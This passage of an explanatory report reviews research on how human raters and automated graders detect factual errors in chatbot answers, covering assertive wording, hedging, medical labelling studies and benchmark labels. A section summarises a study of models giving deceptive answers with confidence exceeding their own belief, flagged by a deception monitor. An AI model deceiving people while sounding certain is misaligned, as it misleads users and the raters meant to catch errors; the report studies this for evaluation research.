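The crowdworkers' ranking of the three conditions was the reverse of the authors' ranking. A developer who had only the crowdworkers' marks would conclude that telling a model to sound authoritative makes it more accurate.

The table also sets an upper bound on the crowdworkers' error recall. If the authors' labels are right and their sample is typical, the crowdworkers found at most 2.2/24.6, or 9%, of the assertive outputs that contained a factual error. The same calculation gives at most 21% for outputs generated with no added instruction and at most 57% for cautious outputs. Actual recall would be lower if some of the crowdworkers' marks were false alarms.

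The sample is small, however. Split over five conditions, 300 examples leave about 60 each, and the published percentages fit 14 faulty outputs out of 57 in the assertive condition and 6 out of 48 in the cautious one. With so few cases, the higher error rate in assertive outputs may be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive outputs. They underestimated the rate of faulty outputs by 22 percentage points in the assertive condition and 5 in the cautious one, and the difference between those gaps is, on a rough calculation, a little over twice its standard error.

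Some of this must come from hurried checking. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers 60p to mark the errors in a pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. The trained staff in Rashkin and colleagues' project spent over four minutes on a single news summary, with the source in front of them. But haste and weak fact-checking can't explain everything. Crowdworkers marked repetition in only 1.2% of the assertive outputs, while Hosking and colleagues found it in 10.5%, and people can spot repetition without looking anything up.

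Complex language did not have the same effect on factual judgements. Crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in both simple and complex outputs. They marked errors in 5.1% of the simply worded outputs and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the authors found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%.

The study's reference labels came from the same people who expected assertive text to hide errors, and they acknowledge that the labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the instruction, which alters the content as well as the tone. To isolate tone, researchers would have to give raters the same false claim in assertive and cautious wording, such as "certainly 1931" and "perhaps 1931", and let them look it up. None of the experiments described below does all of this, but several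 hold the answer fixed and measure whether people believe it.

### Wording and belief

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The participants could rely only on their own knowledge and the model's explanation.

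In one experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each question appeared about equally often with each wording, whether or not the answer was right, so harder questions could not explain the differences. For all three models, readers gave a higher probability that the answer was correct with each step up in expressed confidence. Some of the unsure explanations also contained reasons for doubt, which might have lowered belief on their own, but the shortest versions contained only the confidence phrase and the answer.

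In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), participants saw a hard geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening of the model's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual participants did the task in both that language and English.

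People relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. There was no answer to assess, so the wording must have driven these choices. They also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues' explanation is that hedges are routine in Japanese, so readers take them less seriously. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but this did not reduce the risk because readers discounted the hedges.

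They estimate that risk by multiplying the rate at which strongly worded answers are wrong by the rate at which readers rely on them. In English, 11.3% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to a set of multiple-choice exam questions were wrong. If readers rely on 66.3% of such answers, they will rely on a wrong one about 7.5% of the time. In Japanese, the figure is 11.7%. The multiplication assumes that readers are equally likely to trust right and wrong answers, which may overstate the risk when they know something about the subject.

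Readers relied even more on answers that opened plainly, with no marker of confidence (such as "The answer is..."), than on answers that opened with a strong one. If a rating form tells raters to look for overconfidence only in words like "certainly" and "definitely", they will miss the plain statements that readers trust most.

Lower trust in hedged text is useful only if the model hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a reader gives two right answers ratings of 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers 80% and 50%. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75,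 compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' own confidence, taken from the probabilities they assigned to their answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models had information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. That overestimate may be larger than in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to spread the models' confidence evenly, which brought in more hard questions.

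*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a much larger experiment. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one chatbot conversation, with either a correct or an incorrect answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants had to study the conversation for at least 30 seconds. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63. They could tell the two apart slightly better than chance, but still rated the wrong answers well above the midpoint.

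### Hedging and ratings

Readers can believe a hedged answer less without liking it less. A reader may give "probably 1928" a 60% chance of being right and still prefer it for its honesty. If raters mark such answers down, they penalise the model for admitting doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

The evidence for a penalty is weaker than the evidence about belief. In the second study by Hosking and colleagues, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations don't show whether raters like an answer because it is assertive or perceive good answers as assertive. The cautious instruction also produced the lowest overall scores, which is some experimental evidence for a penalty, but those outputs were shorter and raters may have marked them down for offering less.

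The link between tone and quality also varied by model. At the same quality score, outputs from Cohere's Command 52B seemed less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B, so people sometimes rate modest answers highly. Hosking and colleagues suspected that training on human ratings had contributed to the difference, but they couldn't test this because the two models differed in too many ways.

Automated graders seem to penalise hedging. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of language models as hiring evaluators, seven models scored hedged and confident answers to job interview questions, and all seven gave the hedged answers lower average scores, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. One pair of answers explains Big-O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time or memory use grows with the size of its input. The hedged version says people use it "mainly" for the worst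 case, while the confident one leaves that word out. Here the hedge is more accurate, since the notation can describe other cases too. The confident version also adds a remark on why the notation is useful, so the two answers also differ in content.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two misleading answers would influence them more. The human tasks tested whether a model's "commitment", its rating of how firmly it could defend an answer if challenged, matters to readers. The paper mainly concerns how models rate their own answers. When models gave deceptive answers, their commitment was often much higher than their "belief", which is their rating of how likely the answer is to be correct.

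The readers were student volunteers in computer science, engineering and political science. In the first task, 22 of them rated how confident each response sounded, and 231 responses were usable. These ratings correlated at 0.32 with the model's reported commitment, so commitment accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Responses that the students judged deceptive sounded almost as confident as the others (an average of 7.4 out of 10, against 7.9), so a reader could not have identified them by tone.

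In the second task, students saw two responses to the same prompt, both of which an automated monitor had flagged as deceptive, and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking. The analysis covers 64 choices by 15 students. Asad and colleagues dropped 13 choices because the model had reported equal commitment for both responses, and four more because the student found both equally convincing. Students chose the higher-commitment response in 37 of the remaining 47 choices (79%, 95% confidence interval 64% to 89%). Including the four ties in the total lowers the share to 73%.

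That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 47 choices as independent although each student made several. The paired responses could also differ in many ways besides commitment, since one always came from the original Qwen model and the other from a version trained on unethical answers. One student explained a choice by saying that the preferred response had a more assertive tone and also gave a clearer justification. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not isolate the effect of commitment. The result also concerns influence, not ratings of quality or judgements of truth.

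### Long explanations

There is clearer evidence that the length of an explanation affects readers' confidence in an answer. Steyvers and colleagues varied length in the same experiment as the confidence wording. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the confidence phrase. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

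The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Trusting longer explanations more would have been reasonable if the extra content had helped participants spot wrong answers. However, most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and an expert might find a flaw in 100 words of reasoning that a bare answer would not reveal.

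Hosking and colleagues found a related pattern in quality scores, which rose with output length until repetition became a problem. This is only a correlation, because the outputs differed in length for many reasons. Lambert notes that length also sways preference votes, but people vote for answers they like, whereas Steyvers and colleagues measured which answers people think are true.

### Remedies

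Hosking and colleagues had different people rate facts and tone, but asking about facts separately was not enough to make raters find the errors. The instructions told raters to judge each kind of error separately and explained that a correct but irrelevant response should still pass on factuality. Raters still marked distractors as false and missed most of the errors in assertive text.

Looking for errors first changes the overall score. Raters who marked errors also gave each response a quality score at the end, and in almost every case their scores tracked the error marks more closely than the other group's did. Some of that closeness is expected, since the same people made both judgements. A score can reflect only the errors that the rater found.

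Raters can also label smaller pieces of text. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four widely used collections of summaries, each labelled by people as faithful or unfaithful to its source as a whole. One unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models judge every sentence, then compared the human labels with this strict rule and with the average of the models' judgements. The labels fitted the average better. A summary with nine supported sentences and one unsupported one averages 90% but fails the strict rule, and people often seem to have passed such summaries. A manual review confirmed that a substantial share of the "faithful" summaries contained real errors. This is a good reason to ask raters to label each sentence, although it doesn't show how many more errors they would then catch.

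Developers could also change what the model writes. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence. They set two thresholds, θ_1 and θ_2, for the model's confidence p:

- If p is at or below θ_1, the explanation should say "not sure".
- If p is between θ_1 and θ_2, it should say "somewhat sure".
- If p is above θ_2, it should say "sure".

Participants had seen every wording at every level of model confidence, so the researchers could simulate a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two matched. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy than with ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary explanations came from a separate experiment with different participants and a different prompt, so matching the wording to the model's confidence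 may not account for all of the improvement. No participant used a model that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so the simulation can't show whether people would learn to rely on such a model's hedges.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They usually lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Lacking this knowledge is less of a problem for a rater with a search engine, who mainly needs to know which claims to check.

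Labels placed next to the answer have had less effect. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, some participants saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or a sentence about how much the sources agreed. These displays had small effects on trust, with the plain label earning slightly more than the percentage. The differences between displays disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The comparisons combine high-confidence and low-confidence versions of each display, so they don't show how well a low-confidence warning works. The researchers also interviewed eight users, who interpreted the same percentage in different ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work.

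Feedback had a much larger effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before giving a final answer. The assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

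| | Persuaded by an assistant that was always right | Persuaded by an assistant that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people showed no sign of noticing that one assistant was always wrong. The evidence for the effect of feedback is fairly strong, because one of the experiments varied both feedback and helpfulness in a single design.

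An organisation could give raters similar feedback by mixing in answers that experts have already checked. But raters might learn how much to trust the model instead of how to find false claims. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues had the assistant argue for a false answer in some of the final conversations. Of the participants who had seen it be right four times, 24 then met a false claim. The assistant shifted their confidence towards the false answer about as much as it shifted confidence across all of that group's final conversations. So if a model is right 95% of the time, accurate feedback could make raters less likely to catch the other 5%. The checked answers would need to include many confident errors, with an explanation of how a rater could have found each one.

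## Repeated labelling studies: what raters miss and what expertise adds

To train raters on checked answers, an organisation must know where the errors are, and one careful reading rarely finds them all. Cecil and Freedman measured how many errors a first reading misses. Several people and an automated grader looked for errors in the same chatbot answers, and then medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed the disputed passages.

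### Searching for errors, then settling disputes

The study used 541 answers from three models to questions that patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. For 140 of the answers, the prompt was designed to make the model include a factual error. Any errors in the rest were unprompted. Cecil and Freedman split each answer at its line breaks, which gave about eight sections per answer.

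In the first round of labelling, six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical professionals rated each answer as a whole, then went through it section by section, marking false statements and errors of certainty, risk or urgency. The instructions give "Normal body temperature is always 98.6F" as an example of a certainty error, because people's temperatures vary. The labels therefore cover some overconfidence as well as false facts, although the main analysis merges them into a single "has an error" label.

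GPT-5 then graded the sections. Its prompt said that errors were fairly rare and told it to report one only if it was very confident. A section went to adjudication if the first raters disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Cecil and Freedman added 35 sections whose prompt should have produced an error but where nobody had found one, for a total of 834.

At least one medical expert and one fact-checker reviewed each of these sections. The medical experts were 21 general practitioners, paid $130 an hour, who answered from what they already knew and could say that a section needed research. The 156 fact-checkers, paid about $30 an hour, had passed a skills test and had to look for a source. Both groups gave a first judgement and then read the comments of whoever had flagged the section. The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, and the fact-checkers in 596.

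Individual first-pass raters found only 20–21% of the errors identified in these verdicts. Most of their flags were correct, with a precision of 87% according to the medical experts and 75% according to the fact-checkers. Many of the disputed errors were serious. Before reading any comments, the medical experts judged that 35% of the sections contained an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

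When recall is this low, a majority vote makes it worse. Suppose three raters each catch 21% of errors, and whether one catches an error has no bearing on whether the others do. At least two of them will flag the same error with probability

3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ ≈ 0.11

so a majority vote would record only 11% of the errors. If a single flag is enough to send a section to an adjudicator, the chance that an error gets a second look is 1 − 0.79³, or about 51%. Real raters probably miss many of the same errors, which would narrow the gap between the two methods. But with precision at 75% or more, a flag from one rater is worth following up even if the others saw nothing wrong.

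### Why the grader's precision was both 2% and 90%

How good the grader appeared depended almost entirely on the answer key. Cecil and Freedman built three keys. One used only the sections on which all the first raters had agreed, and the other two added verdicts from either the medical experts or the fact-checkers.

| Answer key | Sections | First raters' precision | First raters' recall | Grader's precision | Grader's recall |
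|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first labels | 1,339 | 100% by definition | 100% by definition | 2% | 83% |
| Medical experts' verdicts added | 1,730 | 87% | 21% | 90% | 71% |
| Fact-checkers' verdicts added | 1,688 | 75% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

Under the first key, only 6 of the 1,339 sections count as errors, because the first raters had unanimously passed the other 1,333. The grader flagged 5 of the 6. Its precision was 2%, so it must have flagged roughly 250 sections in all. About 245 of those flags count as false alarms, but only because no first rater had marked those sections.

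The adjudicators then reviewed these flags and upheld most of them, so most of the apparent false alarms were correct detections. A developer who had used only the first labels would have rejected a useful grader for raising too many false alarms. The two larger keys also include sections on which the first raters had disagreed.

In one of the disputed sections, a chatbot listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The grader objected that ulcerative colitis affects the colon and does not usually cause them. The medical expert saw no error until reading the grader's comment, then wrote, "I was initially wrong".

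The comparison favours the grader, because its flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. An error that only this grader noticed could enter the key, but one that only another model would have noticed could not. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran the grader nine more times and did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash, without sending the new flags to adjudicators. GPT-5's median recall was 67% against the medical experts' key and 74% against the fact-checkers', while Gemini's was 59% and 65%. Precision was between 81% and 83%. Both models still found around three times as many of the known errors as an individual first rater.

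Neither could replace the human raters, however. The original grader passed about 170 of the 834 sections in which medical experts found errors.

### Did the first raters have the same task?

Some of the missed errors were outside the first raters' instructions. Chatbots often cite organisations and journal articles, but the first raters were told that verifying references was not part of their task. They could still mark a reference they already knew to be false. The adjudicators' instructions gave non-existent publications as an example of a minor error, so a first rater who had followed the rules could be recorded as having missed a fabricated journal article.

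This does not explain most of the low recall. Among the sections in which medical experts found errors, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information, which was also outside the first raters' task. If these groups did not overlap and the first raters had caught nothing in either, removing both would raise recall from 21% to about 37% (0.21/0.57). This is a rough upper estimate, since some raters flagged bad citations and some sections had both kinds of comment.

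The first raters and the medical adjudicators also applied different standards. First raters could pass a section if it was "sufficiently accurate to share" with a patient or carer, while medical adjudicators had to treat any inaccuracy, however small, as an error. The same clinician might reasonably pass a slightly wrong detail under the first rule and reject it under the second.

Error recall was low in all three groups, though not equally low.

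| First-pass group | Recall, medical experts' key | Recall, fact-checkers' key |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
| Students in medical training | 22% | 23% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 11% |

This result doesn't show that medical training makes people worse at finding medical errors, because the groups saw different sections and Cecil and Freedman had not designed the study to compare them. The researchers and students also had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could choose whether to look for one. The professionals may have missed more errors by relying on memory than their training helped them find. They may also have applied the "sufficiently accurate" rule more generously because they were thinking about what would matter to a patient. Still, the result suggests that a doctor's quick read is not enough to certify an answer.

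### How firm are the adjudicators' verdicts?

Adjudicators reviewed only sections that a rater or the grader had flagged. About 900 sections that the raters and the grader had all passed went into the answer keys as correct without further review. Any errors in them would make the true recall of both the raters and the grader lower than measured. Cecil and Freedman also didn't give the adjudicators a random sample of undisputed sections, so nobody knows how often they would have found fault with a correct section.

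That matters because they knew from the start that some earlier reviewers had noticed problems, so the task encouraged them to look for faults. On first reading, medical experts judged that 65% of the sections contained an error, and after reading the comments they judged that another 20% did. Some of these changes were surely improvements, as in the ulcerative colitis case, but the experts may also have been persuaded by comments that were wrong.

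Adjudicators also disagreed with each other. Pairs of medical experts differed on 22 of the 114 sections they both judged, and pairs of fact-checkers differed on 66 of 203. Because the experts found errors in nearly everything, their 81% agreement was barely better than chance, with an alpha of 0.05. Across the two kinds of adjudicator, agreement was 73%.

In one case, the fact-checker and the medical expert disagreed about whether Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The fact-checker looked at pages from major hospitals, did not find these symptoms listed among the long-term effects, and concluded that the chatbot had made them up. The medical expert considered them a possible complication for some people but cited no source. Hospital summaries for patients don't list every known complication, so the missing symptoms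 are weak evidence of fabrication.

The two kinds of adjudicator used different methods, and they disagreed on particular sections often enough to make the exact recall figures uncertain. But the first raters found only about a fifth of the errors under either set of verdicts.

### The same pattern in another medical dataset

In *MedExpert*, Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write questions and label errors in chatbot answers. The topics included pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Cecil and Freedman ran their grader on this dataset and sent medical experts 124 sections where it disagreed with the published labels.

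The grader had found errors in 65 sections that were marked correct in the clinicians' published labels, and the experts upheld 51 of them, or 78%. In the other 59, the clinicians had recorded an error that the grader had missed. The experts agreed that 32 of these contained an error and rejected the other 27, which were apparently false alarms.

The 78% is the share of the grader's extra flags that experts upheld, and it can't be converted into an error rate for the whole dataset. Cecil and Freedman also used a broader definition of error than Yarmohammadi and colleagues, who focused on errors that could cause clinical harm. Yarmohammadi's raters might therefore have deliberately ignored a mistake about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes a sample of the fluid around the fetus. But the experts also found errors that are harder to explain this way, such as a misleading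 claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

### Ratings of whole answers

Before marking sections, the first raters in Cecil and Freedman's study scored each whole answer from 1 to 3, where 3 meant that its medical claims were accurate. Answers with higher average scores tended to have errors in a smaller share of their sections (correlation −0.39), but the scores accounted for only about 15% of the variation in that share.

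Most of the longer answers with a perfect average score had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half their sections. When every section of a one- or two-section answer was wrong, the most common rating was still "fully accurate". An organisation that collects only overall accuracy scores would have counted these among its best answers.

Adjudication identified some of the errors in this comparison, so the weak correlation reflects both errors that raters missed and how raters form an overall impression. Either way, a high score is poor evidence that each part of an answer is true.

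### When raters have the verified answer

Raters agree much more when they don't have to discover the truth themselves. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for hallucination detectors that used HalluScore, the set of 827 Arabic questions. Two people labelled the responses of 17 models, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model, compared with an alpha of 0.15 among the first raters of medical answers.

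The raters had a verified answer and supporting evidence for each question, which made errors much easier to catch. For example, a model was asked in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and it replied "1945". The verified answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945, so a rater who has it can see that the model accepted a false premise. A rater who searched only for his year of graduation would find 1945 and might mark the reply correct.

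The task was also simpler, because most of the questions had one short correct answer, while a chatbot's medical advice can contain dozens of claims. The high kappa shows that two people can consistently compare a response with a known answer, but it gives little evidence of how many errors they would find without one.

The competition's second dataset, HalluTruthQA, has 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. An expert in each field verified the reference answers, then two trained research assistants reviewed everything and sent disputed items back to the expert. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the exact type. The subject experts were needed mainly to build the answer key, which people with less specialised knowledge could then apply reliably.

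Agreement is high within each dataset, but the two datasets define hallucination differently. A response with the right conclusion and a false supporting detail counts as hallucinated in HalluTruthQA but not in HalluScore. The competition combined both datasets to train detectors, then tested them on HalluScore alone. The winning detector's AUC for unseen questions fell from 0.94 on the mixed development data to 0.77 in the final test. Alansari and colleagues attribute such drops largely to HalluScore's harder questions, but the different labelling rules may also have contributed.

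### One label, two meanings

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how much the labelling rule matters. Developers of detectors often take a set of questions with short reference answers, have a model answer them, and use an automated method to label each response as hallucinated or not. The method may follow either of two rules:

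- **Support:** a response is hallucinated if the reference fails to support any of its claims.
- **Correctness:** a response is hallucinated if any of its claims contradicts the reference, or if any specific, checkable detail in it is false.

The two rules give different labels when a response adds something true. Suppose the question is when and where Fleming discovered penicillin, but the reference answer gives only "1928".

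| Response | Hallucinated under the support rule? | Hallucinated under the correctness rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | No | No |
| 1928, at St Mary's Hospital in London | Yes | No |
| 1928, at the Royal Society | Yes | Yes |
| 1931 | Yes | Yes |

One person labelled 900 responses from three small models under the correctness rule, checking each against the reference first and searching the web if that wasn't enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 271, with a kappa of 0.81. Agreement was lowest, at 0.69, on questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

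Valjakka and colleagues then gave seven automated graders prompts based on each rule. The human rater had found no hallucination in 147 of the 300 responses from Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 under the support prompt and 40 under the correctness prompt. Its kappa with the human labels rose from 0.02 to 0.62.

GPT-5.4 was following the support prompt, which told it to flag anything the reference did not support, and Mistral's long responses contained plenty of extra detail. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 28 of the same responses under that prompt and 24 under the correctness prompt. Two strong models applied the same written definition very differently, so a developer can't assume that a capable grader will use the intended rule.

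The correctness prompt was also longer and set out its decisions step by step, which might have helped on its own. To separate the effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a step-by-step version of the support prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt for GPT-5-mini. Changing the rule improved agreement with the human labels, while changing the structure had no detectable effect. In another test, when they removed the added details from responses, the share of acceptable responses that the grader wrongly flagged under the support prompt fell from 53% to 23%.

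One person's labels served as the truth throughout, and no adjudicator reviewed the graders' extra flags. The experience with medical answers suggests that some of the 40 responses GPT-5.4 flagged under the correctness prompt may contain false details that the human rater missed. A kappa of 0.81 doesn't rule this out. The effect of changing the rule is much better established than the absolute accuracy of any grader.

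### Correcting an answer instead of marking it

If raters miss errors because they skim, a more demanding task might help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, asked 40 people to correct 150 Chinese-language answers in a word processor that tracked their changes. Four people corrected each answer, and any text they deleted counted as a hallucination. The researchers compared these deletions with existing labels from raters who had highlighted the false words in the same answers.

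Rewriting produced more marked text and more agreement. On average, at least half the rewriters deleted 269 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, while at least half the highlighters marked 195. All the rewriters agreed on 157 of the tokens to delete, but all the highlighters agreed on only 30. Agreement was measured token by token. If k of n raters mark a token, the score is

1 − k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)/2)

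which is the share of pairs of raters who treated that token in the same way. For example, if three of four raters delete a word, three of the six possible pairs agree and the score is 0.5. The average was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for highlighting.

The difference has a plausible explanation. Two people who highlight the same false film title may choose different boundaries, for example by including or leaving out the brackets around its date. Someone who corrects the sentence has to decide what should remain and find out what is true, while someone who only highlights can mark text because it looks suspicious.

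But the study had no answer key, so it can't show that the extra deletions removed real errors. One answer said that David Sandberg's first feature film was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, and that this film won the Palme d'Or, the top prize at Cannes. A participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. That sentence was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, but it no longer belonged in the answer once the title had changed.

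The methods also differed in their tools and number of raters. Highlighters could consult only Wikipedia, while rewriters used either Google or GPT-4o with search, and the choice between those two made no detectable difference to how much they deleted. Up to six people highlighted each answer but only four rewrote it, and four people are more likely to be unanimous than six. A fair test would give both tasks to comparable raters with the same tools, then compare their marks with independently checked errors.

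The rewriters spent an average of 61 minutes on 15 answers, or about four minutes per answer. Participants with a background in computer science deleted about 3,250 tokens each, while the others, mostly from the humanities, deleted about 4,070. Many questions were about history or art, so Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the subject helped. This is plausible, but without an answer key, the humanities students may simply have edited more heavily.

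### Labels in published benchmarks

Developers judge hallucination detectors by how well they reproduce a benchmark's labels, so mistakes in those labels affect how the detectors rank. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, reviewed 23 benchmarks against seven criteria. They treat two as essential: the hallucinations should occur naturally, and people should verify the labels used for testing. The others include long source texts, a range of subjects and models, and training labels with realistic mistakes. None of the benchmarks met all seven criteria.

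Hallucinations generated on request can be misleadingly easy to detect. On HaluEval, a benchmark with wrong answers that a model was instructed to write, a detector trained on labelled examples scored 99.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall. The same method scored 66% and 67% on two benchmarks with naturally occurring hallucinations, so its high score on HaluEval came largely from how easy those wrong answers were to detect.

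Chen and colleagues then built their own benchmark of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts. The texts averaged 9,300 characters, and the longest had 94,000. Eighteen people fluent in English decided whether the text supported each sentence of an answer. Even after two rounds of training with feedback, individual raters were right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

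If two raters made mistakes independently and had only two labels to choose from, the chance that they were right when they agreed would be

0.77²/(0.77² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.92

The actual task had four labels to choose from, which should make agreement on a wrong label even rarer. The real figure was lower, which suggests that the raters tended to make the same mistakes. Collecting more labels per sentence can reduce careless errors, but it helps less when a sentence misleads nearly everyone.

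Chen and colleagues therefore started with two raters per sentence and added a second pair, then a third, if there was no clear majority. In a second round, they used a statistical model to estimate each rater's reliability from their disagreements, and dropped several of the least reliable. This is an efficient way to spend money on difficult sentences, but if the first two raters both overlook an unsupported claim, no further raters check it.

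Automated labels are not a reliable substitute for human-verified ones as an answer key. One automated grader, given a few examples, matched 93% of another automated grader's labels but only 74% of the human-verified labels. Automated graders may make the same mistakes, and a benchmark built from their labels can count those mistakes as correct.

All these labels record whether a supplied text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Training fluent readers and combining their judgements suits that task reasonably well, but would be less suitable for deciding whether a medical textbook is out of date.

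### Which task needs which expertise?

A credential alone is not enough for finding errors, as the medical professionals' low recall shows, even though the comparison between groups was unfair to them. Raters need enough background to understand a claim and notice what is odd about it, as well as time and a requirement to look things up. It is better to have several people search independently, add an automated grader, and follow up every flag than to average the raters' votes. Subject experts are more useful when they check claims one at a time than when they give an overall impression.

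Checking whether a source exists mostly takes patience and skill at searching, but checking whether it supports a claim requires understanding it. A trained generalist can do this for a news article or a patient leaflet. Technical papers are harder, which is why Rashkin and colleagues let lay raters skip them, and why the two postgraduates who checked citations for Fan and colleagues had to understand the papers first. In the spotted fever dispute, the hospital's page was easy for the fact-checker to read, but it was difficult to know how much could be concluded from what it didn't mention.

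Subject expertise matters most when judging disputed evidence, and it may need to be quite narrow. Another disputed answer claimed that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of standard calories. The fact-checker found a children's hospital leaflet that said many teenagers with the condition need 30–50% more than their peers. The medical expert wrote that many children need two to three times the usual intake. Both marked the section as wrong, partly because of other mistakes, but they disagreed about the calories. The expert was a general practitioner, and a dietitian who works with cystic fibrosis patients would be a better judge.

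Experts also need sources. In 12% of their initial judgements, the general practitioners said they couldn't decide without research. Cecil and Freedman kept the experts' clinical judgement separate from the fact-checkers' search for evidence. This helped compare the two, but an organisation that wants the best verdict should combine them. For serious disputes, it should use at least two experts and record any remaining disagreement. Journalists and lawyers who audit assistants in their own fields can often both judge the claims and search for evidence.

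### What is known about commercial practice

Much less public evidence exists about the people who rate commercial chatbots. The best-known example is journalism based on leaked documents and workers' accounts. It describes working conditions but does not measure how accurate the ratings were.

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on new internal guidelines for contractors who rated Google's Gemini through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Contractors had previously been told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidelines, they could no longer skip prompts because they needed specialist knowledge. They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. They could still skip prompts that were missing information or contained certain harmful content.

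Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems are working.

The Guardian reported in September 2025 that the time allowed for some rating tasks had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which a rater might have to read, fact-check and rate 500 words or more. It also reported that GlobalLogic had hired "super raters", some with specialist knowledge or advanced degrees. Specialists can judge claims that generalists can't, but the medical professionals' results suggest that they too will miss errors if they have no time to look things up.

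The rule on skipping would do little harm if someone with the right knowledge followed up each note, because the first rater could still assess the style and check simple facts. It is unclear from the reporting whether anyone did. In Cecil and Freedman's study, by contrast, raters could decline to assess an answer if about ten minutes of searching had turned up no good references. If a form has no such option and nobody acts on the notes, a claim the rater could not judge may look the same as one the rater checked and found correct.

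Google's point about aggregation is only a partial answer. Averaging many ratings reduces random error, but if most raters don't know enough to spot a wrong drug dose, collecting more of their ratings won't reveal it.

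## Professional audits of deployed assistants

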